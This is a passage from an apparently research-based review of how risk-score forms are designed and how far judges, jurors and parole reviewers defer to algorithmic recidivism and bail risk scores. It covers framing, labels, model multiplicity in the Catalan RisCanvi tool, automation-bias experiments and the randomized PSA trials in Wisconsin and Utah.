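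A range also makes it easier for reviewers to choose the figure that supports the decision they already favour, such as 45% for refusal or 25% for release. Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions*, found selective trust of this kind in a simulated hearing on whether to confine someone after a prison sentence for a sexual offence. Mock jurors who chose confinement approved of the assessment when it indicated high risk but were much less willing to accept it when it indicated low risk, even though the substance of the assessments was identical.

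### Percentages, frequencies and framing

Clinicians have reacted differently to the same risk depending on whether it was written as a percentage or a frequency. *Communicating Violence Risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) describes an earlier experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely". According to *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format*, the forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in that experiment also judged the risk to be higher when they saw a frequency.

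One explanation is that people can picture 20 violent patients out of 100 more easily than a 20% probability. Monahan and colleagues tested this idea with 226 clinical psychologists, varying the number format and how vividly the case description portrayed the violence. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. Prison psychologists who prepare parole reports do similar work, so they could plausibly show the same effect.

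Judges may be less sensitive to the format. A separate survey, *Communicating violence risk*, gave each of 403 US judges one of ten versions of a civil commitment case. The judges ruled equally strictly whether the risk was expressed as a label, a percentage or a frequency. But only about 18% of the judges who received the survey completed it, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

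The main practical advantage of a frequency is that the designer has to name a group. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, criticises statements like "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they do not specify who the 10% are. A percentage can also specify the group and the period, as in "Of prisoners with this score, 35% reoffend within two years of release", and may avoid the extra alarm that a frequency can cause.

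A designer also chooses whether to state the chance of failure or the chance of success. In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (Scurich and John, 2011), participants generally favoured commitment when they read of a 26% probability of violence and release when they read of a 74% probability of no violence. A parole form could print both figures side by side, so that the designer's choice of one does not influence the decision.

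### Labels, numbers and the number of bands

Labels are quick to read, and the judges in the civil commitment survey rated them as more useful evidence than percentages or frequencies. A statistical argument also supports labels. Risk tools tend to rank people more consistently than they estimate exact rates, so a percentage from one population can be wrong in another even when the ranking still holds.

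Readers decide for themselves what the labels mean. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, studied this with 309 people who worked on juvenile cases in the United States. About four-fifths were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates. They read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault, whose risk level was given as low, moderate, high or very high. They then estimated his chance of reoffending within a year and said how likely they were to order or recommend placing him away from home.

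Higher labels led to higher estimates, and people with higher estimates were more likely to favour placement. But the label had no simple, significant relationship with placement. Two officers who both read "high" could have quite different probabilities in mind, and each would act on their own estimate. Many participants did not take in the label. The researchers excluded 221 people who failed at least one attention check, and 123 of them had failed the question about the boy's risk level. These were unpaid volunteers filling in an online survey, so professionals may read a real file more carefully.

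Labels without numbers can also make people overestimate risk. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises a 2019 experiment by Ashley Batastini and colleagues with 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Participants listened to a psychologist testify about a defendant's risk of violence. Each heard the result in one of six formats, including a label, a number, a list of needed interventions and combinations of these.

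Participants who heard only "medium risk", or only the interventions, severely overestimated the chance of violence. Those who heard a number gave lower estimates. Adding a bar chart and a medical example to explain base rates made no further difference. In a smaller experiment with 103 former jurors, *A Two-Part Study on the Communication of Violence Risk Assessment Data* also found the lowest risk ratings among people who saw numbers, but every group still overestimated the risk.

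Despite these differences in estimates, the six groups in the 2019 experiment made similar choices about sentencing and release. The researchers suggest that the seriousness of the crime may have outweighed the risk estimate. The groups were also small, with about 26 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even when a clearer form corrects their estimates, reviewers can still differ in how much risk they will accept. In the survey of judges, the strictness of rulings depended partly on each judge's legal philosophy and fear of releasing someone who would become violent.

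The number of bands also matters. With one red band from 30% upwards, the man at 35% gets the same label as someone at 80%, while someone at 29% gets a milder one. More bands would reduce both problems, but if each covered ten percentage points, the man's range of 25% to 45% would touch three of them, and his band would depend partly on chance. Bands much narrower than the uncertainty in the estimates suggest a precision that the tool lacks.

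*Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, a validation of the FoVOx tool for violence risk, recommends giving individual probabilities rather than relying mainly on bands, because bands hide differences in risk and can worsen calibration. *Improving Our Risk Communication* instead develops standardised risk levels for a recidivism scale. A form could use both by printing "35%, high" next to a key that gives the range of probabilities for each label.

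Deciding where "high" begins is still a value judgment that someone has to make. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35% risk should count as high, and whether violent crime should have a lower cut-off than other crime. According to *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, a survey of 26 judges on civil commitment, nobody had previously asked the policy makers where they would set the threshold. A parole board that uses a red band should know who chose the 30% threshold and why.

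### Colour and recommended actions

Colour helps a reviewer find the high-scoring cases quickly in a long list. But red suggests danger and a need to stop, so it can act as a recommendation even when the form does not include one. Shades of one colour would show the order of the scores with less of that suggestion. The form should also print the label in words, since some colour-blind reviewers cannot easily tell red from green.

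The experiments by Batastini, McPhee, Monahan and their colleagues varied words and numbers but not colours, so they did not test whether a red band makes reviewers stricter. A parole board should not assume from them that the colour is harmless.

Research in other fields suggests that showing a risk graphically can affect people's decisions. *Message Delivery Strategy Influences Willingness to Comply With Biosecurity* reports an experiment on disease control at farms. Participants followed the safety rules 58% of the time when they saw the infection risk as a number alone, 67% when they saw a gauge with the number, and 72% when they saw a gauge with a verbal label. The level of risk had a much larger effect, with compliance rising from 26% at a 1% risk to 94% at a 25% risk. Following a hygiene rule has far smaller consequences than keeping someone in prison, so these figures are a poor guide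 to the size of any effect on parole.

Showing a recommended action has clearer benefits. Reviewers can see what the agency's policy implies for the case, and the recommendation helps them treat similar cases alike. But it also obscures the choice of cut-off behind it, and it can influence decisions independently of the score by making an override harder to defend.

If the form includes a recommendation, it should also show the estimate. The former jurors who heard only about needed interventions overestimated the risk, but those who also heard a number and a label did not. For the man at 35%, a form could give his estimate and range, followed by the board's policy of refusing parole above 30%. A reviewer could then disagree with the policy without disputing the prediction.

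### Warnings about the score

Some forms also describe the tool's weaknesses, as *Loomis* requires for COMPAS scores in Wisconsin sentencing reports. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who doubted that judges would be sceptical enough. Citron said that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction".

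*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested such warnings. The researchers asked 878 people in the United States with jury experience whether to grant bail in 50 past cases. They could check the answers because they knew which defendants had reoffended in the following two years.

The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates. But they did not change the bail decisions or make participants better at identifying who would reoffend. Neither rewriting the warnings in plain language nor telling participants that the machine's predictions had low accuracy made much difference, which makes it less likely that accuracy warnings will help.

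The participants were lay people deciding on bail, while the court wrote the warnings for judges at sentencing. Judges might respond differently, especially if a lawyer used the warnings to challenge a score. But reviewers of any kind can't tell from a general warning whether to adjust a score up or down. If the warning described a specific problem, such as a missing conviction record or a tool that overestimates risk for women, they would at least know what to check or which way to adjust.

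### When equally accurate models disagree

The range around an estimate usually leaves out uncertainty about the choice of formula. Designers could often have built another formula from the same records that was equally accurate but rated some prisoners differently. A second formula might put the man at 28% instead of 35%, which would move him out of the red band.

Accuracy figures do not show how often two models disagree about the same person. Suppose each model classifies 70 of 100 people correctly. They agree about everyone if they make the same 30 mistakes, but they disagree about 60 people if they make their mistakes on different people.

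In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured the disagreement with data from RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. RisCanvi uses 43 facts about a prisoner to estimate the chance of a return to prison for a new offence within five years of release. The researchers used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 new scoring models. The models had similar accuracy on the training data and similar differences in error rates between groups, but they weighted the same facts quite differently.

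The researchers then applied all 78 models to 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen models gave a randomly chosen person the same classification 91% of the time. In the worst case, with each model wrong about 35% of the time and the errors spread as evenly as possible across people, two models would agree only about 54% of the time. The real models agreed more often because they mostly made mistakes about the same people.

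Even so, in about 30% of cases at least one model gave a different classification from the others. Most of these people were close to the cut-off, where a small change in the weights can change the classification. For them, the result depended partly on which model the designers chose.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. If one model classifies someone as unlikely to reoffend, that classification stands. In idw's press release *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (10 November 2026), Singh argues that it would be hard to justify a higher rating that arose only because one model was chosen by chance from several equally good ones. The proposal extends the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Spanish law already treats the forecast as uncertain, since it requires a "probability judgment" before conditional release.

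The table converts the error rates for the 2019 group into approximate numbers per 1,000 releases, 290 of which ended in a return to prison.

| Method | False alarms among the 710 who did not return | Misses among the 290 who did |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 37 | 244 |
| One new model, average of ten versions | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 197 | 90 |

Compared with a single new model, the lowest-score rule prevents about 108 false alarms and adds about 41 misses. RisCanvi, the current tool, flags about 83 people per 1,000, while the lowest-score rule would flag about 397. A prison service that adopted the new models and the rule together would therefore rate far more people as likely to reoffend than it does now, even though the rule resolves every disagreement in the prisoner's favour. A different cut-off would change these numbers.

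The rule did slightly better than combining the models, choosing one at random or using the highest score, on a measure that weights accuracy equally for people who reoffend and people who do not. Another useful comparison would be a single model with a higher cut-off, which would also produce fewer false alarms but more misses, and be easier to explain.

The size of the set also matters, because adding a model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it. An agency would therefore have to fix the set in advance and justify it. If each model is calibrated, the lowest of 78 estimates will tend to be too low, so an agency that printed it on a form as a percentage would need to run a new check against actual reoffending rates.

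Singh and Castillo tested predictions rather than decisions, and they call for trials with the staff who use the scores. Those trials should also cover how to handle the scores from other, equally accurate models. An agency could show reviewers the full range, such as "28% to 41% across equally accurate models", so they can see how much a rating depends on the choice of model. But a prosecutor who reads the file could then quote the 41% to oppose parole. Singh and Castillo cite reports from Catalonia that prosecutors opposed parole using the original high RisCanvi scores after staff had lowered the ratings and given their reasons.

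## How far people defer in experiments, and what reduces it

Researchers usually study deference to risk scores with a short online task. A participant reads a summary of a real case, with the defendant's age, charge and criminal record, and predicts whether the defendant will reoffend. The participant then sees a tool's prediction and can revise their own. The researchers know whether each defendant reoffended, so they can check the participant's and the tool's predictions against the same outcome.

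In another version, one group sees the score from the start and a second group never sees it. The second group provides a blind baseline, the rate at which people match the tool without seeing its score. Most of these experiments use bail cases and members of the public, though a few use prison data or professionals.

### Measuring deference

Suppose a participant first puts a man's chance of reoffending at 20%, then sees a score of 50% and settles on 35%. The weight given to the advice is the distance the participant moved, divided by the distance to the score:

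weight = (35 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.5

The weight a person gives the score is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. When one group sees the score and a separate group doesn't, researchers use the unaided group's average as the starting point.

In some experiments, participants answer only yes or no, and researchers count the share of answers that change. If "yes" means a chance of 50% or more, the participant in the example gives the same answer despite moving halfway to the score, so the same behaviour can look like heavy deference on one measure and none on the other.

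Automation bias also depends on how accurate the tool is, so researchers compare how often people are right with and without it.

### How far people move

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, recruited 103 people in the United States, most of whom had served on a jury. Each predicted whether 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction and a note that the program was right about 68% of defendants.

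After seeing the program's advice, participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%), partly because they already agreed with the program 71.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 77.3%, which removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well short of the program's 68%.

These totals also show whether participants deferred at the right times. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one is right, so the accuracy and agreement rates determine how often each side was right in those cases.

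| Per 100 predictions (approximate) | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participant and program agree | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| They disagree and the program is right | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| They disagree and the participant is right | 10.2 | 8.1 |

When participants disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer about a fifth of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Switching gained them 3.5 correct answers per 100 and lost them 2.1. Almost all of the improvement came from the program being right more often than wrong when they disagreed. Green cites this experiment in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* in arguing against relying on human oversight.

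Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that advice had more effect when the program predicted no reoffending, but their experiment is weak evidence that people accept lenient advice more readily. Participants had initially predicted reoffending in 48% of cases and the program in only 32%, so participants had far more opportunities to revise downwards. Advice removed 26% of the disagreements in which the program predicted reoffending and 18% of those in which it predicted no reoffending.

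In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found that people relied more on the score when they could answer on a finer scale. They asked 554 online workers to estimate, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Of these workers, 304 saw a score from a tool with an AUC of 0.67, and they gave it an average weight of 0.61, more than they gave their own judgment.

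Seeing the score made participants more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied it. They wrongly rated 17.7% of the defendants who caused no trouble as likely to fail when they didn't see the score, and 14.8% when they did. The tool alone wrongly rated 10.1%. Of the participants who saw the score, 24% were more accurate than the tool over their 25 cases and 64% were less accurate.

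Participants were also poor judges of both their own accuracy and the tool's. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their ratings of the tool were unrelated to how well it had predicted the cases they saw. But they had a fair idea of how much the score had influenced them. A reviewer's account of having relied on a score may therefore be more trustworthy than their opinion that the score was right.

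### When deference depends on who the defendant is

Green and Chen found that the score had unequal effects by race, but only when it was higher than the unaided group's estimate. In those cases participants gave it a weight of 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower, the weight was about 0.6 for both.

Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This small difference was statistically significant in a comparison of individual predictions but not in a comparison of defendants.

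A larger difference appeared when participants departed from the score. They went above it in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of this difference arose because participants raised the estimate for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the tool had already counted. Black defendants in the data had more of these on average, so hiding a defendant's race would not have eliminated the difference.

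Even so, seeing the score reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, by a similar share of the possible improvement. Among participants who saw it, the false alarm rate was still 18.3% for black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

Stereotypes can also affect whether people accept advice. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe an earlier experiment in which they showed Dutch participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

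The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm again made no significant difference. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. A national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had just broken, so these officials may have been unusually alert to the problem.

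The teachers' jobs have little in common with parole. If selective deference did occur on a parole board, it would be hard to detect, because a member who accepted "high" ratings for one group and questioned them for another could have the same overall agreement rate as one who treated everyone alike.

### Professionals and lay people

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a release decision. The researchers used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, to predict whether a prisoner would return to prison for violent reoffending within two years. Participants read 23 facts about each of 11 prisoners, gave an estimate, saw the tool's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers built each case by mixing facts from similar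 prisoners to protect privacy.

The participants were 541 online workers and 68 students and professionals, some of whom used RisCanvi at work. Experts in fields such as criminology and social work revised 37% of their estimates, compared with about 26% for online workers and 13% for data scientists. These rates are higher than the 7.6% in Florida partly because any movement along the scale counted as a revision.

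The experts' higher rate does not prove they were more deferential, because their first estimates were generally further from the tool's, which gave them more to revise. In later group interviews, experts said they kept their own estimate when they felt confident about it, while data scientists described settling halfway between their own estimate and the tool's. Some experts also believed they were seeing the RisCanvi algorithm they already used, although the instructions said otherwise. With so few experts and only 11 cases, the difference between 37% and 26% is uncertain.

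Revising helped the students and professionals, whose average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The online workers' results were less consistent. In the second round of the experiment, one group improved from 0.58 to 0.67 and another only from 0.61 to 0.62.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite pattern. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Their tasks were unrelated to prisons. Familiarity with the particular tool may explain why the results differ, but neither experiment tested this.

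Newer work also casts doubt on the idea that people generally dislike algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people online to evaluate answers to economics questions and varied what they knew about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. They might feel differently about an algorithm that helps decide whether someone stays in prison.

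### Why people move towards a score

Anchoring is the best-supported explanation for deference. In one experiment, judges rolled a pair of secretly rigged dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave an average of eight months, compared with five for those who rolled a low number. A dice roll contains no information about the case, so trust in the number can't explain the difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several other experiments in which jurors or professional judges showed anchoring.

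In another experiment, online workers rated the same 40 Florida defendants after seeing COMPAS risk scores that the researchers had secretly lowered or raised by three points, keeping them between 0 and 10. The average rating was 3.9 with the lowered scores and 6.0 with the raised ones. Each defendant's two scores were at most six points apart, so on average the ratings moved by at least a third of the difference between the scores.

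This experiment showed that people's judgments shift toward a score even when it contains a sizeable error. But participants had no reason to suspect the altered scores, so ordinary trust in the tool would have shifted their judgments in the same way as anchoring, and only the dice experiment distinguishes the two explanations.

People may also defer to save effort. Portela and colleagues found weak evidence of this in the second round of their experiment. First estimates had an AUC of 0.65 among people who would never see the tool's estimate, but 0.58 in one group who knew they would see it later. The researchers suggest that this group tried less hard because they could revise their estimates. However, the comparison included only 17 people without the tool, and there was no such difference in an earlier round. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites other studies in which time pressure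 and complex tasks may have increased over-reliance, which would also fit this explanation.

A reviewer might also follow a tool to share the blame if things go wrong. In the experiments in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), people read about bail decisions and judged the human or AI system involved. They blamed the two similarly for the same task. This suggests that people can blame an AI adviser, but the participants were onlookers, so the experiments could not test whether reviewers defer to avoid blame.

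Another experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of shared blame. Some participants earned 10 pence whenever they followed the program, right or wrong, but lost 50 pence if they departed from it and were wrong. These participants changed about 15.5% of their predictions after seeing the advice, twice the usual rate. A milder penalty had nearly the same effect, while paying people only for being right had no effect. The payments isolate the effect of making it safer to follow the program, which is one consequence of shared blame, though money is a crude substitute for blame.

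There is less evidence that people trust an estimate more when it looks more precise. In the first round of the Catalan experiment, one group saw the tool's estimate only as a category, such as "high", while another also saw a percentage. After revision, their AUCs were 0.62 and 0.61, so adding the percentage made almost no difference to accuracy. The researchers did not test finer degrees of precision, which they could do by showing one group "35%" and another "35.2%" for the same prisoner.

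### Deciding before seeing the score

Anchoring and effort-saving are both reasons for reviewers to record their own estimate before they see the score. They then have to think about the case before the score can influence their answer, and the agency gets a record of what they would have decided alone.

In the Florida experiment, participants made their own prediction before seeing the program's. When the two differed, they kept their own about four-fifths of the time. They kept most of their correct answers this way, but they also rejected most of the program's corrections. For every 100 predictions, they ended up with about 15 errors that the program would have avoided and 8 correct answers that it would have got wrong. Deciding first therefore leads to many avoidable errors when the tool is more accurate than the reviewer.

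Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithmic advice less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. A reviewer who has just written down an estimate may be particularly reluctant to abandon it.

It is unclear whether people are more accurate when they form their own view before considering the score. In *Disparate Interactions*, 156 of the participants described how they had used the score. Of these, 79 started from the score and 58 formed their own view first, and the two groups were equally accurate. But participants chose their own methods, so differences between the people in each group could have hidden an effect of the order.

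First estimates also become less independent of the tool with practice. In the Catalan experiment, participants' first estimates moved closer to the tool's as they worked through the cases, even though they made each one before seeing the tool's estimate for that prisoner. They may have learned from the tool or only learned to imitate it. A parole board member who has seen thousands of scores could do the same, in which case that member's first estimate would not be fully independent either.

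### Pauses and reasons

Designers can also make the advice slightly harder to reach. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people on a nutrition task. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to decide before seeing it. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were shown the advice and an explanation right away, but they gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

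*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested a similar idea with chatbots by adding a button that people had to press before they could see the model's answer. People consulted the model less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. However, their behaviour also changed on topics without the button. If a parole board added a pause for unreliable scores, members could therefore start to neglect reliable ones too.

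Requiring reviewers to give reasons works differently, because they expect someone else to examine the decision. Zerilli and colleagues found signs that this accountability makes people more critical of algorithms, but its timing may matter. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat focus on making people accountable before they decide. A form that asks for reasons only after the decision may prompt reviewers to defend what they have already chosen.

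These steps also take time. If three panel members each spend five extra minutes per case writing a first estimate and a reason, 20 cases a week would add five hours of work across the panel. The extra five minutes would add little to a full parole hearing, but might double the time a bail judge needs for a case that now takes a few minutes.

### Learning from the tool's errors

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether simple feedback would make people more selective about when they followed a program's advice. After every prediction, participants learned whether the defendant had reoffended. This made no significant difference to how readily they followed the program, even when most of its early advice was wrong.

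Each version of this test had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the participants got far better feedback than any parole board does. Board members may wait years to learn the outcome of a release, and they never learn how a prisoner they refused to release would have behaved.

Seeing errors is different from being taught what causes them. A course could explain, for example, that a tool misses convictions from other countries, and then give staff practice files where this happens. The Florida participants received no such explanation and had to find any pattern themselves.

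Changing how people interact with the tool has had mixed results. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several such changes for pretrial and lending predictions. Some improved performance, but participants did not adjust their reliance to the tool's actual accuracy under any of them.

Training may need to focus on the mistakes that people and tools share. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared programs that made human-like errors with equally accurate programs that made different ones, on tasks that included predictions about COMPAS defendants. People were more willing to accept advice that contradicted their own judgment when it came from the programs with human-like errors. A reviewer is also unlikely to catch a mistake that they would have made without the tool.

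*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) presents another approach, a system that gives advice only when it predicts that the advice will improve the person's decision. In an experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with advice that followed a fixed pattern. In a parole case, however, a prisoner might reasonably ask why the board saw a score for one applicant and not for another.

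In the newest experiment, reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts granted or denied parole in 16 cases, each with an AI recommendation. The cases covered every combination of sex, ethnicity, actual reoffending and recommendation, so half the recommendations were wrong. Explanations about fairness led participants to make fairer decisions. Such explanations may help reduce unequal deference, but decisions can become more equal between groups without becoming more accurate.

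### Deciding in groups

Parole boards often sit in panels, and groups can correct individual errors. Green and Chen note that in a well-known comparison with COMPAS, individual lay people were less accurate than the tool, and they matched it only when the researchers pooled their predictions.

Combining several people's judgments improves accuracy when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three panel members is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If all three adopt the same score, the second and third members add no accuracy. A panel that already has the score when it begins its discussion therefore risks losing much of the benefit of having three members.

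Group discussion does not reliably protect against wrong advice. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues compared groups with individuals on AI-assisted predictions of reoffending. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation.

A panel could combine the two approaches by having members write separate estimates before anyone sees the score and then discuss the differences. The experiments provide some support for each part, but none tested the whole procedure on a parole board.

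The Catalan professionals also wanted team review because, they told Portela and colleagues, staff sometimes adjust their answers on individual risk factors until the final score matches their own opinion of the prisoner. A panel that agreed with such a score would partly be agreeing with a colleague's opinion, and no one would know without checking the original answers.

### From an online task to a parole board

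Participants in these experiments usually saw little more than the facts the tool had used. They had none of the information that a board member can gain by questioning the prisoner, so the experiments provide little evidence about how useful it would be to disagree with the tool based on that information.

The online task is also easier than real work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laboratory participants receive only relevant facts, in the same form for every case. A real file contains police reports, victim statements and informal opinions, which may distract a reviewer from the most important facts.

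The stakes also differ, since the Florida participants completed 50 cases in about 25 minutes and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues charged people more for missing a future offence than for a false alarm, predictions of reoffending rose by 11 percentage points, even before the advice appeared, but people were no more or less responsive to the program. If board members react the same way, fear of a bad release could make them harsher without making them defer more to the risk score.

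Most of the experiments also asked participants for a prediction, whereas a parole board makes a decision in which risk is only one consideration. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, examined whether seeing a score leads people to give risk more weight relative to their other aims. The abstract of a NeurIPS talk on their work, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that the scores made participants more averse to risk. A parole board could therefore become stricter after adopting a tool even if its members' estimates of reoffending did not change.

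## What judges and parole boards do when given a score

Courts in Wisconsin and Utah have let researchers randomly select the cases in which judges saw a defendant's risk score. Both trials concern bail decisions. The evidence on sentencing and parole comes from weaker study designs, and the main parole study covers a single state board.

### The Wisconsin trial

The trial in Dane County began in mid-2017 and tested the PSA, the bail tool with nine factors. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them in even-numbered cases, but not in odd-numbered ones. Imai, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

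In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, none of which the PSA uses.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, one for each person arrested. Staff had calculated the tool's recommendation in every case, so the researchers could count how often the judge's decision matched it, both when the judge saw the recommendation and when the judge did not.

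| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool proposed cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool proposed a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Agreement rate** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

When judges had not seen the tool's recommendation, their decisions still matched it in 69.9% of cases, either by chance or because they weighed similar facts in a similar way. Only the rise to 75.5% when they saw the printout can be an effect of the printout. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* estimates this rise at about 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between 2 and 10 points.

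Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say judges followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but in the published counts, 70% is how often judges agreed with the PSA in cases without a printout. A reader who attributes that rate to the tool will mistake ordinary agreement for heavy deference.

The printout removed about a fifth of the disagreements, and advice had almost the same effect in the online experiment with Florida defendants. The results are this close partly by luck, since the tasks and the people were so different, but they give some reason to think that low stakes are not the only cause of the small shifts in online experiments.

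Judges agreed with the tool more often when they had its printout, whether it proposed a signature bond or cash bail. When it proposed a signature bond, they agreed in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. When it proposed cash bail, they agreed in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. These differences offset each other, so about 75% of defendants received signature bonds in both groups, and a comparison of that share alone would have missed the printout's effect.

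The printout may also have affected decisions about men and women differently, which the overall share would not show. Women received signature bonds in 79% of cases without the printout and 84% with it, while men received them in 74% of cases without it and 72% with it. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The data included only 400 women, and they found no comparable effect on racial differences.

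The same judges decided cases with and without a printout, which may weaken the comparison. If they learned from the printouts what the tool tended to recommend, they may have used that knowledge in cases without one. Their decisions in those cases would then be closer to the tool's recommendations, making the effect of the score look smaller than it was. Imai and colleagues report evidence that the printout in one case did not affect decisions in others, though gradual learning would be harder to detect than an immediate effect.

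### Whether the judges made fewer errors

A judge can make two kinds of error. One is to give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime or misses court. The other is to require cash bail from someone who would have done neither with a signature bond. Court records show the first error directly but not the second, because of the selective labels problem.

Random assignment offers a way round this. Let T be the share of defendants who would commit no new crime if they received a signature bond. Nobody knows T, but it should be about the same in both groups because the case numbers sorted people at random. For each group:

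needless cash bail = T − share who received a signature bond and committed no new crime

Subtracting one group's figure from the other's cancels T. The change in needless cash bail can therefore be calculated from recorded facts alone, even though the amount in each group is unknown.

Without the printout, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime. With it, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did, so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two kinds of error fell by less than 2 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

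The fuller analysis in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which adjusts for criminal history and other facts about the defendants, also found no significant change in errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The printout changed some decisions, but there is no good evidence that it made them more accurate.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover all cases up to the end of 2019. It again found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. The shift was larger for some defendants. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 58% received signature bonds when the judge had no printout, compared with 45% when the judge had one. More frequent use of bail of $500 or less accounted for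 most of the difference.

The prosecution and defence also had the printout whenever the judge did, so some of the shift may have come from lawyers using the score in argument rather than from judges deferring to it.

These changes in bail had no visible effect on what defendants did next. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Danser and colleagues think the likely reasons are that the scores separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County and that bail itself seldom changed behaviour. They estimate that the type of bail affected the conduct of only about 5% of the people arrested.

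If that estimate is right, crime and attendance figures are poor evidence of whether judges deferred to the tool, because judges could have followed it in every case and barely changed the crime rate. Parole decisions are different because someone who stays in prison cannot commit a crime in the community.

### The Utah trial

The Utah trial tested the same tool on a larger scale. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The researchers randomised by defendant, so a person arrested several times stayed in the same group.

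Utah's judges made their first decision without a hearing. They logged into an online system and read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. They could also search for the defendant's criminal history. Nobody argued for release or detention, and the judge never saw the defendant.

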